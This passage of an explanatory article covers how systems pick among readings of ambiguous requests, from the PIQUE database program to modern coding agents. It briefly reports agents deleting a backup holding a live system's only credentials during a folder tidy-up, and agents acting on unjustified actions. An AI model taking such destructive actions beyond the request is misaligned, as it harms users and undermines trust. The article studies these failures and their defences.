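# Using side effects to choose among interpretations of an ambiguous instruction

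## What goes wrong when a request can be carried out in several ways?

People often give instructions to computer systems without knowing how those systems work. An instruction can be clear to the person who gives it even though the system could carry it out in several ways. One answer comes from research in the early 1980s on programs that let people use a database in plain English. In *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates* (1981), Kaplan and Davidson, two computer scientists at Stanford University, proposed that the program should estimate what the user believes about the database, list the changes that would satisfy the request, and prefer the one that least alters the database as the user understands it. The idea draws on database theory and philosophy. It is also relevant today to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands or editing files) given vague instructions.

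The two researchers gave a fuller account in 1983. Davidson and Kaplan, in *Natural Language Access to Data Bases*, imagine a company that keeps its staff records in two tables. One lists employees:

| Employee | Salary | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | Inventory |
| White | 35 | Marketing |
| Brown | 25 | Sales |
| Smith | 25 | Sales |
| Pullum | 25 | Sales |

The other lists departments:

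| Department | Manager |
|---|---|
| Sales | Jones |
| Marketing | Baker |
| Inventory | Fisher |

A user asks a system for a list of employees and their managers. The list shows that Adams works for Fisher, White works for Baker, and Brown, Smith and Pullum work for Jones. The user then asks the system to change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker. The system replies that it has done so, but it has also moved Smith and Pullum to Baker. When the user asks for the average salary of Jones's employees, the answer is $0, and a request for their names returns nothing. The user discovers the reason only after asking for the original list again.

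The system could do what the user wanted either by making Baker the manager of Sales or by moving Brown to Marketing, which Baker already runs. It had no way to choose between them, so it picked the first.

| Employee | Manager before | If Baker takes over Sales | If Brown moves to Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker |
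| Smith | Jones | Baker | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones | Baker | Jones |

The user saw only a column of names and wanted one of them changed, so the request did not seem to involve a choice. The list did not mention departments, and as Kaplan and Davidson noted of their earlier version of the example, the user does not necessarily know that the database contains any. In their survey *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995) retell the example and remark that the result would look erratic to such a user. More careful wording would not have helped much, because to rule out the bad outcome the user would have had to ask for Brown's transfer to another department, which requires knowing that the departments exist.

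The problem arises because the user's view differs from the system's underlying structure. The underlying structure is how the system actually organises its data or parts, in this case two tables that connect through departments. The user's view is the simplified picture the user works with, in this case a single list of people and their managers. The system could make either of two changes, and each is a candidate action, meaning a concrete change that would literally satisfy the request. A side effect is a change the request did not ask for.

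Giving Smith and Pullum a new manager is a side effect inside the user's view, since it alters lines that the user has seen. Moving Brown has a side effect outside the view, because he now belongs to Marketing, and that might matter to him a good deal. In the larger database that Davidson and Kaplan use later in the paper, Sales is in San Francisco and Marketing is in Los Angeles, so moving Brown, the tidier of the two changes, also changes where he works.

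### Tables, keys and views

The example uses a few ideas from the relational model of data, which Codd (1970) set out in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. Codd wanted people to be able to use a large data bank without knowing how the machine stores it, such as the order of records in a file. He still expected them to know the names of the tables and their columns, but users of a program that accepts plain English don't need to know those either.

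A table, which Codd called a "relation", is a set of rows that share the same columns, and each row is a record. A key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose value identifies exactly one record. In the company's database, the employee's name is the key of the first table and the department's name is the key of the second. The department column in the employee table therefore works as a cross-reference, with each entry pointing to one record in the other table.

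A join follows those cross-references by matching the record that puts Brown in Sales with the record that puts Sales under Jones. This produces a longer row containing Brown, Sales and Jones. Dropping the middle column leaves Brown and Jones, which is one line of the list the user saw.

In database terms, that list is a view, a virtual table that the system computes from the stored ones. PostgreSQL, a database system in current use, does not store a view's contents but reruns the underlying query each time someone refers to the view, according to the manual page for its *CREATE VIEW* command. The PostgreSQL tutorial chapter *Views* recommends using views liberally because they hide details of the tables that may change. Hiding the structure is therefore deliberate, and it is good design for most purposes.

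One more idea explains why the two candidate actions behave so differently. A functional dependency holds when one value fixes another. Each employee works in one department, so the employee fixes the department. Each department has one manager, so the department fixes the manager. Put together:

employee → department → manager

The arrows do not run backwards, since Sales has three employees. Designers rely on such dependencies to avoid storing the same fact many times. Because the database stores the manager of Sales in one place, the company can record a new head of Sales by editing one record instead of three. In the dialogue, this design caused the damage, because the system's edit to one record changed the manager of three people.

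### Why questions are safe and changes are not

Questions about the view cause no trouble. The system answers them by reading the stored tables, and Davidson and Kaplan point out that a well-formed question gets the same answer however the system maps it onto those tables. But when the user asks for a change to the view, the system has to translate it back into changes to the stored tables.

Write D for the current state of the stored tables and F for the recipe that computes the user's view, so that the view is F(D). The user asks for a change u to that view and expects to see u(F(D)) afterwards. But the system cannot edit the view directly, because it exists only as the result of a computation. It has to find a new state of the tables, D′, such that

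F(D′) = u(F(D)).

This is the view update problem, in which someone requests a change in terms of the view and the system must translate it into changes to the underlying tables. F yields exactly one view for each state of the tables, but a given view may correspond to one state, many, or none.

Moving Brown to Marketing solves the equation exactly. Promoting Baker also makes the requested sentence true, but it isn't an exact solution because it makes two extra changes to the view. Davidson and Kaplan let their program consider both kinds of change, which matters when no exact solution exists. There can also be more than one exact solution. If Baker ran both Advertising and Marketing, moving Brown to either department would produce the same list of employees and managers, and the user could not tell from that list which one Brown had joined.

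Ordinary database software mostly doesn't choose among interpretations. PostgreSQL applies changes made through a simple view of a single table to that table, but by default it treats a view that combines several tables as read-only. A programmer who wants people to edit such a view must write a procedure that converts each requested change into changes to the tables. The programmer, who knows the structure, therefore decides in advance what a request like the one about Brown will mean. Davidson and Kaplan wanted a program that could make that decision itself, on any database, using little more than the database's recorded structure and the conversation so far.

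### Impossible, ambiguous and pathological requests

Davidson and Kaplan distinguish three ways in which a request that makes sense to the user can cause trouble underneath.

A request is impossible when a constraint that the user cannot see rules out every way of carrying it out. In one example, the user lists the names and employee numbers of the Sales staff (Brown is 554, Smith 222, Pullum 181) and asks the system to change Smith's number to 103. No one on the list has that number, but Adams, who works in Inventory, does, and the database permits only one employee per number.

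A request is ambiguous when the system could carry it out in several ways. For example, a user might ask a program to change the teacher of course CS345 from Smith to Jones. The program could change the link between teacher and course, which is surely what the user meant. It could also change Smith's name to Jones, or renumber a course that Jones already teaches as CS345. People reject these odd readings without noticing them, but a program needs a rule to tell them apart from the sensible one.

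A request is pathological when every way of carrying it out has side effects that the user did not anticipate. Brown's case is not pathological, because moving him leaves the rest of the list unchanged. In the larger database, departments belong to divisions run by vice presidents, and the user asks the system to replace Lasker with Kline as the vice president in charge of Sales. If Kline takes over Lasker's division, Inventory also gets a new vice president. If Sales moves to Kline's division instead, it also comes under Hannan, who shares that division with Kline. Davidson and Kaplan present this request as genuinely ambiguous, but it also meets their definition of a pathological request, so the categories overlap.

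Near the end of the paper, they also use "pathological" in another sense, for requests whose real purpose no program could be expected to discover. For example, the user might have wanted the company to fire Brown and hire a different person named Brown to work for Baker. They suggest that the best a program can probably do in such cases is give enough feedback for the user to notice the mistake.

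Today's coding agents have the same problem outside databases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files, two of them junk. Three of four agents also deleted a backup containing the only copy of a live system's credentials. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it doesn't state the right operation, object or scope, and finds that agents mostly guess when given one.

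### The method in four steps

Davidson and Kaplan built their answer into a prototype called PIQUE, short for Program for Interpretation of Query/Update in English. They demonstrate it on four worked examples and report no trial with users, so the paper is evidence that the method can run and give sensible results on small cases, and not much more than that. The program handles a request for a change in four steps:

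1. It infers the user's view. PIQUE keeps a user model, its own estimate of that view, which it builds from what the user has mentioned in the conversation. After the first question in the dialogue, the model contains employees and managers but no departments.
2. It lists candidate actions. For the request about Brown it finds the two described above.
3. It ranks them, using general rules that favour changes which leave the rest of the user's view alone. Giving Sales to Baker could change other people's managers and moving Brown could not, so the move comes out ahead.
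4. It acts or asks. PIQUE moves Brown to Marketing, and the new list differs from the old one in a single line. With the vice presidents it finds no winner, so it offers the user both options and describes each by its effect on the list that the user has seen. With Smith's number it makes no change and explains that Adams, in Inventory, already has 103.

The choice between the two candidates depends heavily on the first step. If the user had asked about departments beforehand, Brown's transfer to Marketing would itself have been a visible change that nobody requested, and the choice would have been much less obvious.

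## How can a system tell what the user believes about its structure?

PIQUE infers what its users know about the database from the words they type, without asking them. It uses something that any program that answers questions in English must already produce.

### From a question to a view

To list employees with their managers, the program has to find the route between them that runs through departments. Davidson and Kaplan call the set of routes that a question needs its connection graph. PIQUE accepts only questions whose joins form a chain, so each graph is a single line. To get from the graph to the user's view, PIQUE keeps the concepts that the user mentioned and drops any that served only as stepping stones. Four questions from the paper's dialogues show the difference:

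| What the user asks for | Connection graph | What goes into the view |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and their managers | employee – department – manager | employees, managers |
| The locations of the employees | employee – department – location | employees, locations |
| Which vice presidents run which departments | department – division – vice president | departments, vice presidents |
| Names and numbers of employees in the Sales department | number – employee – department | employees, numbers, the Sales department |

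Small differences in wording can change the view. The last user said "Sales department", so the view included departments. When PIQUE refused to give Smith a number that already belonged to Adams, it could therefore explain that Adams works in Inventory. Davidson and Kaplan note that without this detail, the user might not realise why Adams was missing from the list.

When a request for a change arrives, PIQUE has to decide which view the user has in mind. It keeps the views from the conversation in a stack, with the newest on top, and works downwards. Write M for the concepts and relationships that the request mentions, and V₁, V₂ and so on for the views, starting with the most recent. PIQUE picks the first view Vᵢ for which

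M ⊆ Vᵢ,

which means the most recent view that contains everything in the request. Davidson and Kaplan say that the real matching rule is more complicated than this, but they don't spell it out. The request to change Brown's manager mentions an employee, a manager and the link between them. All of these are in the view that the first question produced, so PIQUE takes the user to be editing that list. If no view passes the test, the request's own connection graph supplies one. The request about Brown would therefore make sense even as the first line of a conversation.

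The stack also lets PIQUE track the user's focus. Suppose the user lists employees with their managers, then employees with their departments, and then asks for Brown's manager to change. The newer view contains no managers, so it fails the test and PIQUE falls back on the older one. This affects what counts as a side effect, because Davidson and Kaplan treat changes to the current view as more important than changes to views the user has left. Moving Brown to Marketing would alter the department list the user saw a moment ago, but in the list he is now editing it would change only Brown's manager. The user still knows that departments exist when he goes back to managers, so PIQUE's user model records what he is looking at as much as what he knows.

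### Why the model is conservative

Davidson and Kaplan call this strategy conservative because a concept enters the view only after the user has shown some awareness of it. They argue that PIQUE's view will therefore never be more complex than the user's own, and that its explanations will never mislead anyone by introducing a new concept. It should err only by underestimating how well people know the database, which makes it "pedantic, rather than mysterious".

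The request about the vice presidents shows what that pedantry would look like. PIQUE describes one of the two options by its effect on the user's list, which is that Hannan would also become a vice president in charge of Sales. Someone who knew about divisions would probably rather hear that Sales would move to Division II, which is shorter and explains why Hannan is involved.

The guarantee depends, however, on people understanding the words they use and on their beliefs being true, even if incomplete. Davidson and Kaplan assume that a user's conception is typically a subset of the tables, columns, links and records that are really there. PIQUE computes the view from the real data, so the view can be incomplete but can't contain a false belief. Yet the list of employees and managers could easily lead a user to believe, wrongly, that the company records a separate manager for each person.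 Caution in attributing beliefs also has a drawback when choosing actions, because a change to something that the user knows about but hasn't mentioned won't count against a candidate.

### What a question takes for granted

A richer user model, already common in artificial intelligence, was an explicit list of what the user knows. Davidson and Kaplan cite Philip Cohen's 1978 work on planning speech acts for this approach. Such a list could include what a personnel manager has learned on the job, as well as mistaken beliefs, but someone or something has to fill it in and keep it current. Davidson and Kaplan defend their much simpler model as adequate for ranking candidate actions, and refer readers to Davidson's 1982 conference paper on user modelling and focus for more detail.

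Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, had already found a way to detect some false beliefs from wording alone. The method relies on a convention of cooperative conversation, which is that people who ask a question should think more than one answer is possible. Someone who believed that Sandy never took the prelims would have no reason to ask "Did Sandy pass the prelims?", because they would already know the answer was no. A system can therefore infer that the person asking believes Sandy took them. Kaplan calls such a belief a presumption, meaning a proposition that follows from all but one of the question's direct answers, whereas a presupposition follows from every direct answer. For example, asking which day John goes to his weekly piano lesson presupposes that he has one.

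Kaplan's question-answering program, CO-OP, turned this into a procedure. It represented each question as a graph, with one node for each set of things the user mentioned. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" produces a chain of four:

students – Fs – courses – Linguistics

The user presumes that every connected piece of this chain matches something in the database, for example that there are courses, that some of them are in linguistics, and that some students got Fs. A chain of n nodes has n(n + 1)/2 connected pieces, which makes ten here, including the whole question. If the whole question found nothing, CO-OP ran the smaller pieces as separate questions and reported the smallest that failed. If there were no linguistics courses, it reported that. Answering "None" would have been correct but would have reinforced the user's mistake.

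The method needs no knowledge of students or exams, only a vocabulary, the grammar of the question and the database. PIQUE follows the same principle. But CO-OP tests beliefs about what the database contains, and only when an answer is empty. Beliefs about how the database is organised are harder to infer. Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, give the example "Who lectures on a course that over eight students go to?" The user might think that the database records attendance when it records only registration, or might just be speaking loosely. "Which course has more than one lecturer?" is clearer evidence of a mistaken belief if the database allows only one lecturer per course, and they argue that the system should then explain the rule instead of running the query.

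If a system rejects a question without explaining why, the user may keep a mistaken belief about what the system contains. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe users who keep rewording questions about salaries because they think the wording is at fault, when the system actually holds no salary data.

Programs that use language models to turn English into database queries face the same difficulty. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions*, as its short title might run, is a 2025 paper on such programs; 

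its writers knew of only a preliminary analysis of questions that the database cannot answer, a group that includes those with wrong presuppositions. *ABISS* (2026) has a category for questions that need tables, columns or relationships that the database lacks. Putting a question in that category establishes that the system can't answer it, which is still a step short of working out what the user thinks is there.

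### Can language models infer these beliefs?

A language model can use evidence that PIQUE ignored. *McMining* (2025), for example, looks for students' false beliefs about a programming language in the code they write. It warns the model that code can run correctly and still show a misconception.

Nobody appears to have given a language model PIQUE's task, which would mean asking it which tables, files or components a particular user knows about and checking the answer with that user. The nearest test is *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has 390 cases in which a user makes a request because of a mistaken belief. A hundred of them concern software. In the paper's opening example, a program stops because it can't find a package, so the user asks the agent to reinstall it. Reinstalling doesn't help, because the package is already installed and the program is running in a different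 Python environment, which has its own set of packages.

The model under test receives the user's request and what the user saw, and in some runs five or ten turns of earlier interaction. It has to infer the belief and propose a solution. A second model marks the answers against a checklist, so each score is the percentage of points covered. These are the results on the software cases for the four strongest models in the test:

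| Model | Belief, no history | Belief, ten turns of history | Solution, simply asked to help | Solution, also told to infer the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 66 | 75 | 24 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 72 | 20 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 69 | 49 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62 | 73 | 21 | 28 |

Both solution columns are for runs without history. The models could describe much of what the user believed, and more after seeing the user at work. But when Ruan and colleagues only asked for help, three of the four models covered less than a quarter of the points in a good solution. Telling the models to infer the belief as part of the answer helped all four, so part of the difficulty was using the inference.

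These scores could overstate or understate how well a system can infer real users' beliefs. A language model wrote the beliefs and requests, and a validation step kept only cases with enough evidence to infer the belief, so these users' beliefs are probably easier to infer than those of real users. However, none of the four models tested is its developer's strongest, so a stronger model might score higher.

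Ruan and colleagues also had software engineers read 100 real coding sessions, each more than eight turns long. In 47 of them the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both, and the engineers traced 25 of those to the user's limited view of the project or of the environment it ran in. The user who asked about Brown was in a similar position. The agents recognised the gap and acted on it in only 9 of the 47 sessions. In 22 they followed the instruction literally, and in 16 they asked a question that did not address the user's mistaken belief. Long sessions may be more likely than short ones to contain such instructions, so 47% could be too high for coding sessions in general.

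The same gap between inferring a belief and using it appears in much simpler tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) evaluated three small open models on tests that included the short everyday stories of *SimpleToM* (2024), in which some characters lack information that others have. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behavior to 63.2%.

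A language model's ability to follow beliefs in stories may carry over to beliefs about software. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that a group of components in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, tracks where a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components also play a part in tasks about photographs that no longer match the scene, so they aren't specific to people's beliefs. A user's outdated belief about a database is another representation of this kind, though the paper did not test that case.

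Language models also sometimes attribute beliefs to people without evidence, a mistake that PIQUE's design was meant to rule out. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) compares models' accounts of what two people believe during a shared search task with a reference record. Some accounts contain "unsupported beliefs", which sound plausible but have no basis in the dialogue or the surroundings. A system that assumed without evidence that the user knew about departments could produce the mysterious explanations that Davidson and Kaplan wanted to avoid.

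Some coding agents now keep a lasting user model, but it mostly holds information other than the user's beliefs about the codebase. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that stores past sessions, summarises each one and combines the summaries into a profile of the developer. With simulated users and vague instructions, the pair solved 59.7% of tasks, against 18.1% for the coding agent alone. The profile covers goals, preferences and working style, such as which library a developer likes to use, but not what the developer thinks the codebase contains. *TARS* (2026), an assistant inside a code editor, is closer to PIQUE because it models what a developer understands about unfamiliar code, but it uses the model to tailor its explanations, not to choose between possible changes.

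## Where do the candidate actions come from?

For the request about Brown's manager, PIQUE lists two candidate actions, but the database allows many more. The system could create a Special Projects department, put Baker in charge and move Brown into it, and any other department name would work just as well. Davidson and Kaplan point out that most requests have infinitely many literal solutions, mainly because a program can always create dummy values and links. PIQUE therefore has to shorten the list before ranking it, which it does by keeping only the changes it can derive from the user's wording.

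### Sense, reference and opacity

Wording matters because different descriptions of the same thing can call for different changes. In Davidson and Kaplan's example, "Dr. Smith", "the instructor of CS100" and "the youngest assistant professor" might all refer to the same record in a university database. A user asking for this person's phone number gets the same answer with any of the three. But changing the instructor of CS100 to Dr. Jones gives the course a new teacher, while changing the youngest assistant professor to Dr. Jones would mean editing someone's age or rank.

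The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, roughly the way it picks that thing out. The three descriptions of Dr. Smith share a reference but differ in sense. In many sentences only the reference matters. Istanbul is Constantinople, so if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, Constantinople does too. Other sentences don't allow one name to be swapped for another with the same reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but doesn't seem to believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. W. V. Quine called a position in a sentence where the swap fails "referentially opaque."

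Philosophers disagree about why the swap fails in reports of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case that is closer to a database update. If there are nine planets, "the number of planets" and "nine" refer to the same number. But swapping one for the other turns the true sentence "the number of planets could have been eight" into the false sentence "nine could have been eight". A description can refer to different things in different circumstances, and a request for a change is about circumstances that don't exist yet.

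Davidson and Kaplan turn this into a procedure. They treat the sense of an expression as the steps by which the program looks it up, and its reference as the record that those steps currently return. Write e for the steps and D for the current state of the tables. If e(D) is Smith, then a request to change this to Jones asks for a new state D′ in which the same steps lead to Jones:

e(D′) = Jones.

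The candidates are the changes that achieve this by altering either a link between records along the way or a value in the last record.

### One ship, three descriptions

Suppose that a shipping database links each ship to a dock and each dock to a port. The Totor is in dock 12, which is in Naples, and no other ship is there. "Totor", "the ship in dock 12" and "the ship in Naples" therefore all refer to one ship, but they take the program along paths of different lengths. Davidson and Kaplan compare what happens when a user asks the system to change each of them to "Pequod":

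| The user's words | Tables the program consults | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| "Totor" | Ships | Rename the ship |
| "The ship in dock 12" | Ships, docks | Rename the ship, or move the Pequod into dock 12 |
| "The ship in Naples" | Ships, docks, ports | Rename the ship, move the Pequod into dock 12, or move the Pequod's own dock to Naples |

Each extra link on the path adds a candidate. Some candidates depend on what the database contains. The system can move the Pequod only if a ship of that name already exists. If one does, and ship names must be unique, the system can't rename the Totor "Pequod". Moving a dock to another port is absurd, and PIQUE ranks it low, but the grammar of the request doesn't exclude it.

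PIQUE generates the two candidates for Brown in the same way. To find Brown's manager, it follows a link from Brown's record to the record for Sales, which lists Jones as manager. PIQUE can change the link, which moves Brown out of Sales, or change the name in the Sales record, which makes Baker its manager.

A change also has to satisfy the request literally for PIQUE to list it. PIQUE doesn't list relabeling Baker's department as Sales, because the request was to change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker. The relabeling would make Baker one of Brown's managers, but Jones would still be another. PIQUE does list changes that break the database's rules, such as assigning Adams's employee number to Smith, so that it can explain why it won't carry them out.

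### What the short list misses

The 1981 version of the program used two explicit restrictions. Kaplan and Davidson required every change to be of the same type as the request, so a request for a deletion could lead only to deletions. They also let the program alter only records that the request mentioned or that lay on a path between such records. These rules rule out the invented departments without requiring any knowledge of how companies work, and Kaplan and Davidson did not expect them to exclude many sensible changes.

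Both rules can still exclude what the user wants. Suppose someone asks the system to delete Brown from the list of employees and managers, meaning that he no longer reports to anyone. The right change is to clear the department in his record, but this is a replacement, so the program can't consider it. It could only delete Brown's entire record or delete the record for Sales, which would also take Smith and Pullum off the list.

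PIQUE could also miss what the user meant in the original request about Brown. The user may have wanted Brown to stay in sales and report to Baker, with Smith and Pullum still under Jones. Since each department has one manager, the database could represent this only with a second sales department. PIQUE would not include that option among its candidates, because it requires a new record that isn't mentioned in the request, so it would move Brown to Marketing.

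A list that is too short can also make an unclear request look clear. Someone looking at a table of docks and ships who types "Change Totor to Pequod" probably wants a different ship in the dock. PIQUE would list only renaming the ship, because the name "Totor" leads straight to the ship's record. If a Pequod already existed and names had to be unique, PIQUE would reject the renaming and report that it could not do what the user asked. Ranking can't help here, because it only chooses among listed candidates. Kaplan and Davidson acknowledge a "definite risk" that the program will overlook better options, and suggest giving it more knowledge of its subject.

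### Asking a language model for the alternatives

Language models have some of the knowledge that PIQUE lacked, and they can write out several readings of a request in plain English. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list up to five interpretations in a single response, each with its own answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", one database query applies the budget to both genres and another applies it only to thrillers. The model writes the interpretations one after another, so each new one can depend on the earlier ones.

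Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score. For an ambiguous question, the score was the share of the valid answers that the model found. For a clear question, it was the share of the model's answers that were valid. A model that found one of two valid readings therefore scored 0.5, and so did a model that answered a clear question correctly but added a spurious alternative. The test used 131 ambiguous questions from Ambrosia, a collection of questions about databases:

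| Model | Method | Questions with every valid reading found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Ten separate answers | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Instructions to list readings | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Instructions to list readings | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | Instructions to list readings | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Training to list readings | 74.1% |

The small model had been trained on other questions from Ambrosia, whereas the two commercial models had only instructions, so the comparison favours the small model. Newer models might also do better. Two of Ambrosia's three kinds of ambiguity come from English grammar rather than the database. AmbiQT, another collection, is closer to Brown's case because its ambiguities come from the tables. For example, "List the ids of all students" is ambiguous only if the database has both admission numbers and roll numbers. Without training on AmbiQT, the small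 model found every reading for 49.1% of the questions in AmbiQT, compared with 38.2% for a model almost 60 times larger that had only instructions.

Training of this kind can also produce too many readings. Saparina and Lapata trained another version of the model on questions about short passages. When a question had only one right answer, about 41% of the answers that model listed were correct.

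Models often leave out readings that they could have handled. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) restated each missed reading as an unambiguous question, and the models answered 49–66% of these correctly. Even when a model could answer every unambiguous version of a question, it gave all the readings of the original only 12–28% of the time.

In other cases the model misses a reading because it lacks the relevant knowledge. PIQUE derives its alternatives from the structure of the database, but a language model can list only the readings it knows about. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book* that has several correct answers, one of which is Scarlett Johansson. A model that knows only the 2016 film will treat her as the only answer. Similarly, an agent that hasn't discovered that the company has departments can't suggest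 a transfer.

### When every sample agrees

Some researchers look for alternative readings without asking the model for them. They give it the same request several times and compare the results, expecting an unclear request to produce different ones. On Ambrosia, ten separate answers never covered every reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, directly tested whether unclear programming requests produce different results.

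Richter and Papadakis used three sets of Python tasks, in versions with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each generated up to 25 programs per task. They counted two programs as the same interpretation of the task if both gave the same output on every test input.

Underspecified descriptions produced more varied programs on average. But on the underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of 378 beginner-level problems, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on 50–73% of tasks. With 25 programs, this was true of 24–62%. On 23–55% of the tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the tests, compared with 10–16% for the original descriptions. For example, one original problem asks for the largest value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned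 the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer.

A little arithmetic shows why a few matching samples prove so little. Suppose that a model departs from its usual reading with probability ε each time. The chance that k samples all miss the alternative is

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

If a model would produce an alternative program 26% of the time, ten samples still have about a 5% chance of missing it. Ten matching programs therefore can't rule out less likely alternatives with 95% confidence. Richter and Papadakis calculate that ruling out alternatives above 1% with the same confidence would take 300 samples per task, which would cost over $391 for the MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 samples can't reveal a reading that the model never produces.

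The tasks were mostly short functions and the vagueness was artificial, so the rates may differ for real requests. "Wrong" also means different from what the benchmark's tests require. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) is about choices that have no correct answer until a person supplies one. With these too, if the samples matched, the user would not see that there was a choice to make.

Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, may be part of the reason a model's candidates lack variety. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence from models before and after this stage. Most models leaned strongly towards a single interpretation after tuning, while the earlier versions produced more variety. Using more than one model may restore some of that variety. *Pinning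 Decisions Before Failure* cites results from Orchid, a test with deliberately ambiguous programming tasks. Two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for two programs from different models.

A system can also ask a model directly whether some other action would fit the request. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a check that does this before an agent acts. For example, if a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, both paying and declining would fit. An alternative counts only if its tool suits the task and its details, such as names and amounts, come from the request or from earlier results. PIQUE's restriction to the user's wording is similar but narrower. The model that looks for alternatives doesn't see the agent's proposed action, because it might then just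 find reasons to justify that action.

She and her colleagues tested the check on 148 runs in which an agent had taken an action that the request did not justify, mostly because the request was underspecified. Across 11 models, the check missed an average of 2.1% of these runs, while a single-prompt check for misalignment missed 44.3%. These figures cover the whole check, which also looks for wrong tools and wrong details, so they don't isolate the search for alternatives. That search is also easier than PIQUE's task because it has to find only one other action, not all of them.

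## How are candidates ranked by their side effects?

PIQUE chooses among its candidate actions without knowing anything about companies or shipping. It prefers the candidate that least disturbs the user's picture of the database, an idea its designers took from the philosopher David Lewis. Most of the information it needs for this is in the schema, the database's record of its tables, the links between them and the rules they must satisfy. Davidson and Kaplan accepted that a detailed model of the subject would lead to better choices, but they thought building and running one for every database might be prohibitively expensive.

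### Four tiers

PIQUE sorts the candidates into four tiers. From worst to best, they are:

| Tier | Example | Will PIQUE ever do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a semantic constraint | Giving two employees the same number | No |
| Goes against a pragmatic guideline | Moving a dock to another port | Yes, if nothing better is available |
| Has side effects on the user's current view | Making Baker the manager of Sales | Yes, if nothing better is available |
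| Has no side effects on that view | Moving Brown to Marketing | Yes |

A semantic constraint is a rule about which states the database may be in. One example is the ban on shared employee numbers. Other constraints limit a value, such as a ceiling of $45,000 on salaries, or require one record to exist before another can refer to it, so that an employee can't be assigned to a department that has no record. PIQUE never carries out a candidate that breaks a semantic constraint.

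One pragmatic guideline is to rank candidates by how likely their changes are. Database designers may label a column static if its values rarely change, or dynamic if they change often. They use these labels to decide how the software should look up information, and PIQUE also uses them to rank candidates. Davidson and Kaplan also suggest general rules, for example that names change less often than other things.

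The guidelines and the preference for avoiding side effects are only heuristics. Suppose a user asks to change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod, and no ship has that name. The only candidate is to rename the Totor, so PIQUE would do that, even if ships rarely change their names.

A candidate's tier matters more than how much it changes. A candidate that alters one static value ranks below one that alters fifty lines of the user's list, which seems too strict. A static label records how often a value changes in general, but PIQUE uses the label only after someone has asked for a change. Departments occasionally move to another city, and when one does, the label lowers the rank of the correct reading.

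### Actual and potential side effects

PIQUE could find each candidate's actual side effects by trying it out on the current data. Making Baker the manager of Sales would have two side effects, because Smith and Pullum also work there. Davidson and Kaplan regard actual side effects as in a sense accidental, since their number depends on who happens to work in Sales at the time. Potential side effects are those that a candidate could have in some state of the database that the constraints permit.

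Write S(a, D) for the unrequested changes that action a would make to the user's view when the database is in state D. The actual side effects are S(a, D) for the current state, and the potential ones are

P(a) = ⋃ S(a, D′), over all permitted states D′.

If P(a) is empty, the action has no side effects on the view now and couldn't have any with different data.

PIQUE ranks candidates by their potential side effects, partly for consistency. Suppose Smith and Pullum leave the company, leaving Brown alone in Sales. Promoting Baker and moving Brown would now produce the same list, so a ranking by actual side effects on that list could not distinguish between them. The same request might then lead to a question or a different result because of two unrelated departures. PIQUE would move Brown whether or not Smith and Pullum had left.

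Potential side effects also take little computation to find, because PIQUE can work them out from the schema without searching the data. The ranking therefore doesn't slow down much as the database grows. The worst tier does depend on the data, since whether Smith can have the number 103 depends on whether somebody else already has it. Davidson and Kaplan's claim that none of their heuristics refers to the current state of the database therefore can't be quite right.

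PIQUE has the drawback of marking down harmless candidates. If Brown were alone in Sales, putting Baker in charge would leave Brown in his job and change nobody else's line on the list, but PIQUE would still transfer Brown.

### The graph rule

To check for potential side effects, PIQUE treats the user's view as a graph. Each table behind the view is a node, and each join is a line between two nodes. If every record in one table matches only one record in the other, the line becomes an arrow from the first table to the second. The list of employees and managers gives

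Employees → Departments

because each employee works in only one department. A table is a root if the arrows lead from it to every other table in the graph. The rule is that a change to a root table has no side effects on the view.

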